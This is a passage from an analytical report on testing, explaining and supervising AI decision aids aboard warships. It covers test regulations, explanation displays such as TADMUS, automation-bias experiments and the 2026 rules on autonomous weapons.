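Someone therefore has to check a sample of labels once better information is available. If a staff checks 100 labels a week, the normal error rate is 5%, and ten errors trigger an investigation, there will be a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the check will have only about a 55% chance of catching the increase in any given week. CSET recommends that units also record flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents, and regularly renew their certification to use such tools.

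### Scarce and secret wartime data

Navies have plenty of recordings of merchant ships but few of attacks. Even if each of the 200-odd attempted Houthi attacks on American naval forces had produced a usable recording, and the attempts were spread evenly across the 48 combinations of conditions in the camera example, each combination would have only about four recordings. An opponent may also save some radar settings for wartime or change tactics once the fighting starts.

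Secrecy reduces the usable data further. Under the Ministry of Defence directive, a model built with classified data must have at least the same classification, and combining many items may raise that classification. Fewer engineers can then test the model, and sharing it with allies is harder.

Simulation can supply some of the missing data. *UA-Bench* (2026) points out that a recording made at sea mixes a ship's own sound with the effects of the water it travelled through, so researchers cannot vary one and hold the other fixed. In a simulation, they can place the same ship at a different depth or range and calculate what the hydrophone would receive. They can also safely simulate rare and dangerous situations.

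A simulator cannot supply facts that nobody knows, such as how an enemy missile behaves in a mode it has never used in public. A network may also learn to rely on an unnoticed quirk of the simulator. If developers train and test the network in the same simulator, the quirk will raise its score in both training and testing. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of simulated signals but only 70% of 200 real ones. Without the real signals, the navy would have believed the 95% figure. A navy with few wartime recordings should therefore probably keep most of them for testing, even though developers would like them for training.

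### Which official requirements bind

In the American system, instructions and manuals set requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The manual on AI therefore binds the services, while the guidebook only advises them. The British directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. No later version of the manual or the directive appears to be public.

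| Step | American manual | British directive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Testers must keep a set that developers never see | Training, test and verification data must be separate; verification data should come from a separate collection where possible |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The testers' own set must include new kinds of example | Developers must show safe behaviour outside the approved conditions |
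| Manipulation | Tests must cover deceptive inputs and corrupted training data | Security analysis must cover both |
| Updates | Plans must define what triggers a new test | Tests must cover both old and new behaviour |
| Service | Testers must help detect changes in data and support a return to earlier versions | Users must monitor conditions and performance |

The American manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the Pentagon considers its test procedures for them immature. That leaves out the language-model assistants in headquarters and the cyber-defense systems trained by machine learning.

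DOT&E can approve exceptions to the manual's requirements for the programmes it oversees. The January 2026 memo lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" to AI and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not based on a statute. The memo does not mention the manual, but much of the manual's detail on learned components is department policy, which the board could presumably waive.

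Compliance is uneven too. Officials acknowledge that projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

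The British directive applies to all defence projects that include AI, but its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The directive is to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and finds that the duty to monitor has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. Without such terms, a supplier may have little reason to provide the data needed for monitoring.

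NATO has agreed on principles but relies heavily on its members to apply them. Under its reliability principle, NATO expects a system to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them throughout its life, through alliance or national certification. NATO (2023) announced work on an AI certification standard, due by the end of that year, but in November 2024 the British directive still described it as in development. For now, a navy's binding requirements come mainly from its own government.

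### Can a good record justify trust?

A good track record is better evidence of reliability for a pump than for a component that learns from data. Engineers know which parts of a pump wear out and which conditions strain it. But a sonar classifier may have been right about 950 of the last 1,000 ships without anyone knowing which sounds it relied on. If it had learned to recognise the local ferries, its record would be of little use for predicting how well it would work in other waters, and no one could tell this from the record alone.

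Unfamiliar situations are a greater problem in war, because the opponent has every reason to create them. Nagy (2022), in *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*, considers surprise inherent in warfare and cites battle decision aids that failed "catastrophically" when given information outside their limits. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, says that AI may bring safety risks that are hard to quantify.

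Nagy, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, nevertheless thinks repeated wargames and operational tests can justify trust in software. This is a good but limited reply. A record from ten ports, four seasons and several kinds of attack is much stronger evidence than an equally long record from one harbour, even if nobody can see how the software works.

According to the British directive, developers of AI that replaces a human decision may also be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. A navy does not know exactly how a tactical action officer thinks either, but it qualifies the officer through examinations and exercises.

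But that comparison requires the human error rate, which navies have not published. Also, if one operator in a hundred misreads a new fishing radar, the mistake affects one ship, but a hundred ships carrying the same classifier may all misread it on the same day. A record of varied tests can therefore justify relying on a learned component in similar conditions, particularly where a person has time to check the result. It is a weak basis for automatic fire against a weapon that nobody has recorded. The directive forbids adopting AI for uses that carry too much risk of this kind.

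## Showing the reasons for a recommendation

Tests measure how often a decision aid is right over many cases, but an officer has to decide whether to act on a single recommendation. If an aid is right 95% of the time, the officer cannot tell from its record which 5% of recommendations are wrong, so many designers also display the reasons for each one. These reasons are useful if they match what the software did and officers use them to reject bad advice, but dangerous if they only make officers more willing to agree.

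### The TADMUS experiment

The Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) ran the best-documented trial of such a display with naval officers. Its researchers first studied experienced teams using existing displays in a simulator. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first judgment of a contact when new information contradicted it. They usually judged a situation by matching it to a familiar one and only occasionally worked out a new explanation for puzzling facts.

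The researchers then built a prototype for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. It mostly rearranged data that the ship's system already held, and left the decisions to the officers:

| Panel | What it displayed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | Current data on the selected track |
| Track profile | The track's past altitude and range, and whether it and the ship could fire at each other |
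| Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest point at which each would work |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it |
| Comparison to norms | How well the track's data fitted known kinds of contact |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks and recent changes |

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested a prototype of the system with eight expert teams. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The missions involved many ambiguous contacts in a short time. The researchers varied the order of missions and displays so that practice would not favour either arrangement.

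At set points in each mission, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the mission. There was no difference late in the mission, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or aim radar at more of them, but some of the experts thought holding back was right in these missions.

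Teams using the prototype exchanged less basic sensor data by voice. Messages that repeated, interpreted or corrected earlier ones made up about 20% of the total with or without the prototype. Fewer of them concerned speed, altitude or radar emissions, which the prototype displayed, but questions about where a track was on the map, which it did little to answer, were as common as before. The paper's abstract also reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, which is a broader claim than these results support.

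Even the evidence for a drop in sensor messages is statistically weak. The test result (t = 2.16) just passes the usual significance threshold if all 16 pairs of runs are independent, but each of the eight teams evidently supplied two pairs. With eight independent comparisons, one per team, the same value would fall just short.

Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so nobody knows which ones helped. Observers recorded once a minute what the officers were attending to, and found them using the prototype 66% of the time. The officers mostly used its upper half, which held the track summary, the track profile and the response manager. The panel that gave reasons was in the lower half. The gains therefore probably came more from putting basic facts where officers could see them than from explaining the threat assessment.

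The teams had also had little practice with the prototype, and a simulator cannot reproduce the fear and noise of a real attack. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), Johnston, Paris and Smith described a follow-up that could have answered some of the remaining questions. They planned to track the tactical action officer's eye movements to find out which panels the officer used at critical moments. Four teams had finished by then.

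### Evidence for, evidence against and assumptions

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish displays that tell the user what to do from displays that describe the situation. They preferred the second kind because an officer who receives only the instruction "engage" has to work backwards to find out whether it makes sense. Officers who had tried earlier versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

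The basis for assessment panel applied this idea to a contact's identity. Suppose the software assesses an aircraft as a threat, in a situation much like the one the Vincennes faced. The panel might list:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Closing on the ship | Climbing | The aircraft carries a weapon |
| No answer to radio warnings | Inside a commercial air route | The pilot heard the warnings |
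| Took off from a partly military airfield | No fighter radar detected | The flight is not a delayed airliner |

The assumptions may be the most useful part because each one gives the officer something to check. They can ask a friendly aircraft to look for weapons or have someone compare the airline timetable with the actual take-off time. The panel also listed missing information, which is easy to overlook when the rest of the screen is full.

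Its designers hoped to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits a first impression. Hutchins and colleagues cite an experiment that found this bias among trained naval air defence personnel. They also cite a study of army intelligence analysts in which the bias shrank when displays explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions. In the TADMUS experiment, officers thought the panel helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the published results do not compare the number of such attacks with and without it.

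Officers differ in how they use the reasons a system gives. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed officers several designs, including a window of hypotheses, evidence and assumptions similar to the later panel. He grouped the officers as analysts, validators and reluctant users, and one preferred a screen without that window.

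A plain list of reasons gives each one equal space, so three weak reasons to suspect an aircraft can look more convincing than one strong reason to leave it alone.

### Displaying a threat rating

Liebhaber and Feher tried to correct this when they designed a display for their threat-rating algorithm. They proposed seven guidelines:

| Guideline | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Open a window beside the selected track on the map | Keep the information near the contact |
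| Display the rating as a graphic, labelled high, medium or low | Avoid a false impression of precision |
| Show how the rating has changed | Help the officer follow the contact's behaviour |
| List every cue the algorithm uses, with its current value | Let the officer verify the data |
| Put the most important cues first | Match the order in which officers work |
| Show how much each cue raises or lowers the rating | Prevent too much reliance on the first few cues |
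| Keep a separate list of tracks in order of threat | Give an overview at a glance |

In the earlier example of a low, fast aircraft, altitude added 1 to the threat rating and speed added 1.8, bringing it to 4.8. The proposed window would draw a bar for each increase, with the speed bar almost twice as long. Bars on the opposite side would mark cues that lowered the rating. An officer who knew that the altitude reading was unreliable could discount that bar.

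The officers Liebhaber and Feher consulted did not want to see the 4.8. They considered threat a matter of judgment and thought a number would make the rating look more accurate than it was. Three verbal levels were enough for them. Liebhaber and Feher also cite research in which graphics worked better than numbers for judging whether something was more or less threatening.

This objection is sound for a seven-point scale built from expert opinion, but it applies less to a figure that testers have measured. If testers found that labels of a given type were right 85% of the time in coastal waters, the officer loses information when the screen displays only "high confidence". Three levels also hide changes. If "medium" runs from 3 to 5, an aircraft whose rating climbs from 3.2 to 4.8 stays at "medium". The proposed window would partly solve this by plotting the rating's history on all seven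 levels.

The guidelines draw on earlier studies and conversations with officers. Liebhaber and Feher had not tested whether crews made better decisions with the window, and they called for a usability study before anyone settled its final design.

### Explaining a learned model after the fact

The fourth guideline requires the listed cues to be the ones the algorithm uses. Designers can easily meet this requirement when the algorithm follows written rules, because each bar corresponds to a step in the calculation. A neural network may combine thousands of inputs in ways that nobody can summarise as a short list, so engineers use a second method to produce an explanation after the network has answered.

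Feature attribution is a common method of this kind. It scores each input's influence on the answer, often by changing the input and measuring how the answer changes. Suppose a model gives a contact a 90% chance of being hostile if it is fast or fails to answer IFF, and a 10% chance otherwise. If a contact is fast and also fails to answer, changing either input alone leaves the answer at 90%, so both inputs get a score of zero. Yet changing both lowers the answer to 10%, an 80-point difference that neither score reflects.

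Another method, Shapley values, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. It gives speed and the missing reply 40 points each. A valid IFF reply would leave the estimate at 90%, but an officer might reasonably conclude from these scores that it would cut the estimate to 50%. Both methods' scores are arithmetically correct, but they could mislead someone who doesn't know how the method works.

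Rowe (2023) writes in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* that identifying the parts of a neural network behind a surprising conclusion is "sometimes possible but unreliable". His team at the Naval Postgraduate School trained eight kinds of model to identify ship types from AIS tracks, then altered the data in small steps. The most important attributes differed from one kind of model to another, and in many kinds the importance of each attribute also seemed to shift with every alteration. If a small error in a ship's reported position can change the stated reason for its label, an officer should not put much weight on that reason.

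A language model can write a rationale in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but can be less accurate. Suppose a sonar classifier labels a ship a tanker because of an electrical hum from the hydrophone that recorded most of the tankers in its training data. A language model given the label and a description of the sound may write that the slow propeller beat is typical of a loaded tanker. A sonar supervisor would find this plausible, and it may be true of the ship, but the classifier did not use the propeller beat. A language model's explanation of its own answer has the same problem, because it is newly generated text that may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

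Testers can check a rationale by changing the feature given as the reason. If they alter the propeller beat in 100 recordings and only two labels change, the beat is probably not the reason. If 70 labels change when they filter out the hum, the hum probably is. Nobody on watch has time for this, so it has to be done ashore.

An explanation can also accurately describe how the software reached its recommendation when the software relies on a false assumption. In the two-missile example, an optimiser could correctly show that its forecast uses a 70% success rate for each interceptor, even if the real rate is 40%. The explanation is still worth displaying because an officer who knows about recent misses can question the 70% figure.

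### Comparing a recommendation with an alternative

People often want to know why software recommended one action instead of the one they had in mind. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to explain this for software that steers ships away from collisions. For each possible manoeuvre, the software adds up penalties for collision risk, breaches of the navigation rules, departure from the planned course and other factors, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

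In a simplified example with invented costs, the software compares a turn to the right with slowing down:

| | Collision risk | Navigation rules | Departure from plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Slow down | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The explanation mentions the factor on which the chosen manoeuvre compares best with the alternatives, here collision risk. It then expresses this factor as a measure a navigator can use, such as the closest distance to the other ship. Because the reason comes directly from the software's own calculation, it avoids the problem with generated rationales. But it is selective, and leaves out that turning right takes the ship much further from its planned course.

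Four experienced marine officers tried the explanations on recorded traffic situations. They generally liked having the explanations, especially when several vessels were involved, but reported more mental work. One officer ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the planned path on the screen was clear enough. In the hardest situation, three of the four rejected the software's manoeuvre, mainly because they wanted to contact the other ships first and try something else. The software did not consider radio contact, so no explanation of its calculations could have resolved their objection.

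Jose and colleagues did not measure performance, and they caution that people may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty. The officers could also pause and rewind the video, which a crew under attack cannot do.

### Better decisions or more agreement?

Experiments outside the navy have compared people's decisions with and without explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

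Whether this helps depends on how often the advice is right. If it is right 80% of the time, then by those figures people would make the correct decision 63.9% of the time without explanations and 67.2% with them. Near the busy airway in the first section's example, where only about one alarm in three is real, they would be correct 50% of the time with or without explanations. Explanations that mainly increase agreement are therefore least useful where false alarms are most common. These percentages also give all mistakes equal weight, though wrongly accepting a recommendation to fire may be far worse than wrongly rejecting one.

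*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model did not improve people's average accuracy. People relied more on the AI's predictions, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and less predictable, and a tactical action officer may not have a few extra seconds to spare.

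Explaining a recommendation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, well below the 76% they were told the AI had achieved in the past. The explanation raised their average confidence rating from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy.

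The eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its participants valued explanations but accepted about as many recommendations as before. They looked more at the explanation and less at the work schedule they were supposed to be judging. If naval officers did the same, a panel of reasons could draw their attention away from the altitude readout that would contradict it.

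Software might avoid this by showing evidence instead of defending its answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend". *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that the user choose a hypothesis, such as "this is an airliner", and ask the software for evidence for and against it. The software need not recommend anything. The TADMUS panel also listed evidence on both sides, but it displayed its own assessment as well.

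Showing people the evidence is a sensible idea, but results so far are disappointing. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a version that displayed evidence only on request. People asked for little of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that those who reported relying less on the AI tended to use the underlying evidence more. The evidence may have made them more independent, or they may have used it because they were already independent.

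Another approach is to show people an explanation first and withhold the recommendation for a short time. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites work suggesting that this can help. A headquarters planner could easily work this way, but a crew with less than a minute to stop a missile would not have time.

### Experiments and surveys with mariners

Most of these participants were not sailors, and trained navigators may use information better. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The researchers varied how much of the system's inputs, reasoning and plans appeared on the screen. Navigators understood the situation better when the screen showed more, and they didn't report a higher workload. But they took longer to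 understand the system's plan when the screen included its reasoning, and the researchers advise care in time-critical work.

This is stronger evidence for explanations than the ratings from four officers, because the researchers measured what navigators understood. Better understanding should help people catch mistakes, but the researchers did not measure whether it did.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey that ran from December 2025 to April 2026 and was funded by Belgium's defence research institute. Sixty-six people finished it, about half of them captains or watch officers. They looked at images from two collision-avoidance situations, one simple and one crowded, and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with a mock explanation that scored the importance of speed and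 rudder.

Respondents were moderately favourable toward the assistant and trusted it about equally in both situations. They mostly said it had not changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising, since their own answers were generally right and the assistant always agreed with the correct answer. Because the assistant never gave bad advice, the survey cannot show whether explanations would have helped respondents notice it. The survey also had no separate group that used the assistant without explanations, so the favourable ratings may have had little to do with the explanations.

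In the written comments, some respondents expected the assistant to give young officers confidence or save time. Others worried that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves, or that faulty sensors and jamming would lead to wrong advice. An explanation based on speed and rudder would not help officers detect advice based on bad sensor data, because it would look as reasonable with a false position as with a true one.

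### Is a good test record enough?

One could argue that navies should focus on how well the software performs, not on whether it explains itself. Officers use radar without knowing how its circuits work, and they trust it because it has passed tests and is usually right. An explanation does not lower the software's error rate, and most of the experiments above give little reason to think that it helps people find the errors. Nagy's argument for trusting a good test record also supports this view.

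Performance should come before explanation, because a well-tested aid without explanations is safer than a poor one with persuasive explanations. A convincing rationale should never replace test results. But a test record covers only the conditions tested, and an officer may know something about the present case that the software does not, such as that the IFF equipment failed an hour ago. The officer can use that knowledge only if the screen shows that the recommendation depends on a missing IFF reply.

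In combat, the most useful reasons are probably a few facts the officer can check: whether the aircraft is climbing, when it last answered IFF, and which sensors are faulty. Longer explanations are better suited to planners and testers, who have time to investigate them. A tester who discovers that a classifier relies on the hum of one hydrophone can have it retrained before it goes to sea.

Software can sometimes warn that an answer is doubtful without explaining how it reached that answer. Rowe's team proposes running several kinds of model on the same data and treating frequent disagreement as suspicious, because an input that an opponent has found to fool one model will seldom fool the others. But models trained on the same data may share its gaps, so they could all give the same wrong name to a radar missing from that data.

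Navies can test explanations much like the rest of an aid, by planting wrong recommendations in simulated missions and counting how many the teams reject. Eight teams, as in the TADMUS experiment, would probably be too few. Suppose each team receives five wrong recommendations with explanations and five without, and the teams reject 60% of those with explanations and 40% of those without. Even if explanations had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. With 20 teams, it would arise about 5 times in 1,000. Both figures assume that a team's responses are independent, so the real trial would need to be somewhat larger. It should also measure how many correct recommendations the teams reject and how long they take to decide.

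## Who may decide, and whether supervision works

An officer can reject a wrong recommendation only if the rules leave the decision to a person and there is enough time to make it. American rules let a ship's software fire without human approval in some circumstances, and the fastest attacks may leave almost no time for an officer to decide.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under it, designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That does not mean a person has to approve each shot. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

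| What the software does | Category | Special approval by three senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Autonomous weapon | Usually needed before development and again before use |
| Does the same to defend a crewed ship against a sudden or very large attack, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Not needed |
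| Finds, tracks and ranks targets, but an operator selects which to engage | Semi-autonomous weapon | Not needed |
| Does work that is not part of a weapon system | Outside the directive | Not needed |

The automatic modes of Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System fit the second row. The Department of Defense directive already allowed such defence in its 2012 edition.

The exemption covers systems intended for use against equipment, so a system designed to shoot down missiles qualifies even though it may mistake a crewed aircraft for one. It still needs realistic testing, and operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The display must also give clear feedback on the system's status. The Gettysburg's crew evidently lacked that feedback for IFF.

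The directive does not cover some of the tools described earlier. It excludes mines such as CAPTOR, which could attack a submarine with nobody supervising. It also excludes cyber tools, including software that defends a ship's networks automatically.

The senior review may rarely have been used. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it for urgent military need, and Breaking Defense (2023) could not determine whether any weapon had ever gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving "appropriate levels" of judgment as ambiguous as before. The phrase is little help to a designer deciding whether four seconds is enough time to object.

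### The rules in late 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. Experts still disagreed at the time about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

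The memorandum keeps commanders responsible for how they use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this places accountability within the chain of command rather than with an outside regulator. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval, which reduces suppliers' influence. Earlier in the year, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic for refusing to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

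Congress may add more detail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would require a way to intervene or terminate, a fallback to manual control, enough monitoring data for the operators, and records of how the software selected its targets. These requirements are much easier to test than "appropriate levels". The draft was not yet law in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

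British policy also leaves the amount of human control to be decided case by case. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) does not rule out AI in weapons, but it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", wording close to that of the British policy.

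The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The United States and Russia objected to it, and *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) found diplomats doubtful of agreement on the last day. The group holding the talks nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) called the agreed text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

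The convention's members could have opened such talks at their review conference, which Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists for 16–20 November. Even if they did, states would still have to write and ratify a treaty. For now, warships operate under national policy and the existing law of war.

### Why advice may get less scrutiny

Suppose a threat-ranking aid mistakes an airliner for an attacker and ranks it first. The airliner is destroyed whether the ship fires automatically or an officer approves the shot after glancing at the list for five seconds, but the system is an autonomous weapon only in automatic mode.

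An aid built into the combat management system is normally part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's design and testing rules apply to it. A separate planning tool such as Maven is probably not a weapon system, which would put it outside the directive even when it helps staff choose targets. The international draft leaves a similar gap because a tool that only makes recommendations does not engage targets.

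Such tools are still subject to some rules. Commanders must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, the Pentagon's AI test manual covers many learned components, and the British directive applies to every defence project that includes AI. Lighter rules also make sense for much advisory software, such as a program that forecasts fuel use.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that rules and criticism should address particular systems, because objections to one often do not apply to another. This supports regulating each tool according to what happens if someone accepts a wrong answer from it. By that standard, a target-ranking aid needs nearly as much testing as an automatic weapon if its users have little time to check its answers.

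### How much time a person has

In a hypothetical example, a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in about 83 seconds. The ship needs 10 seconds to form a track and identify the missile, and 5 seconds to launch an interceptor after the order. The interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship.

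| Event | Time after detection | Missile's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 seconds | 25 km |
| Track and identity ready | 10 seconds | 22 km |
| Last moment to order a shot | 57 seconds | 8 km |
| Last moment to launch | 62 seconds | 6.5 km |
| Interception | 67 seconds | 5 km |
| Missile would reach the ship | 83 seconds | 0 km |

The officer therefore has about 47 of the 83 seconds for review. If the ship is to have time for a second shot, and needs 5 seconds to see whether the first one hit, the officer has about 27 seconds. If four missiles arrive together and the officer reviews each separately, the officer has about 12 of the 47 seconds for each.

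By the same calculation, a missile flying at twice the speed of sound leaves about 10 seconds for a single shot. A second shot is impossible, even in automatic mode, because the first interceptor would have to leave the ship at the moment of detection.

An officer can check a few facts in 47 seconds, but more time does not guarantee a better decision. Captain Rogers on the Vincennes had more than three minutes, and nobody corrected the false altitude in that time.

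Headquarters staff usually have far longer. The three-hour check of a 60-statement draft in the earlier example fits into a 72-hour planning cycle. Staff planning the next day's operations can also ask for a new photograph or consult someone who disagrees. The argument for automatic approval in missile defence therefore hardly applies to such plans. The greater danger in a headquarters is that staff skip checks they have time for, as officials reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.

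### Automation bias in experiments

M. L. Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, studied supervision of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Cummings warned that people tend to stop looking for contradictory information once a computer offers a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse.

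In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how many missiles one person could manage. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance dropped once people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

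That experiment measured overload, not whether people accept bad advice. Overload still matters when a person must approve recommendations, because an officer who spends 10 seconds on each of four recommendations a minute is busy 67% of the time. One more recommendation a minute raises this to 83%.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured automation bias more directly in a civilian experiment. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention and some without. When the computer failed to give a prompt, students using it responded to about 59% of the events, compared with about 97% for students without it. Some students also followed a wrong instruction from the computer even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

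The comparison is clear, but students have less training than a ship's crew and less reason to care about the result. More recent work has used military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, some with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

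A brief introduction to an aid might therefore leave a crew overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn did not test this directly, since they compared members of the public with different backgrounds and did not train them. Few public experiments appear to give serving officers wrong advice and count how often they accept it, so nobody outside the services can reliably estimate the rate of automation bias aboard ship.

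### Rejecting sound advice

People can also trust an aid too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions. Telling them why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. Displays that explain an aid's output could also lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

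A crew near a busy airway, where most alarms are false, could easily learn to ignore alarms, including correct ones. Captains may also dismiss good information for reasons unrelated to software, as the Stark's captain did.

The value of human approval depends on how often people make each kind of mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment on explanations described earlier, people without explanations rejected about 40% of wrong advice and 30% of correct advice. Suppose officers did the same with 100 recommendations to fire, and every rejection prevented a shot:

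| Recommendations to fire | Wrong shots prevented | Correct shots prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 95 correct, 5 wrong | 2 | 29 |
| 33 correct, 67 wrong | 27 | 10 |

In the first case, which might resemble a raid in open ocean, approval is worthwhile only if a wrong shot does more than about 14 times as much harm as a missed attacker. In the second, which resembles peacetime near an airway, approval is worthwhile even if a wrong shot does only a little over a third as much harm as a missed attacker.

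Trained officers should do better than the people in that experiment. If they rejected 80% of wrong recommendations and only 5% of correct ones, they would stop four wrong shots and about five correct ones in the first case. A navy can't tell whether requiring their approval makes its ships safer until it measures both rates with its own crews.

### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

The most direct evidence supports training people with an aid that is sometimes wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly. The training did not remove the problem completely, and the experiment was small.

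Crews need simulators to practise catching an aid's errors, because real errors may be too rare to learn from. If an aid is right 99% of the time and an officer receives 50 serious recommendations in a deployment, there is a 61% chance that all 50 are right. The officer could finish the deployment believing that the aid never fails. Exercises should also include correct advice that looks surprising, or crews may learn to reject anything unexpected.

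Showing operators the system's current condition also seems to help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 pilots in simulated icing conditions with an aid that recommended a response. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others could see its confidence change. Those who saw the changes had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. A warship's display could mark IFF as faulty in the same way, though a confidence figure will not help if the software fails to detect the fault.

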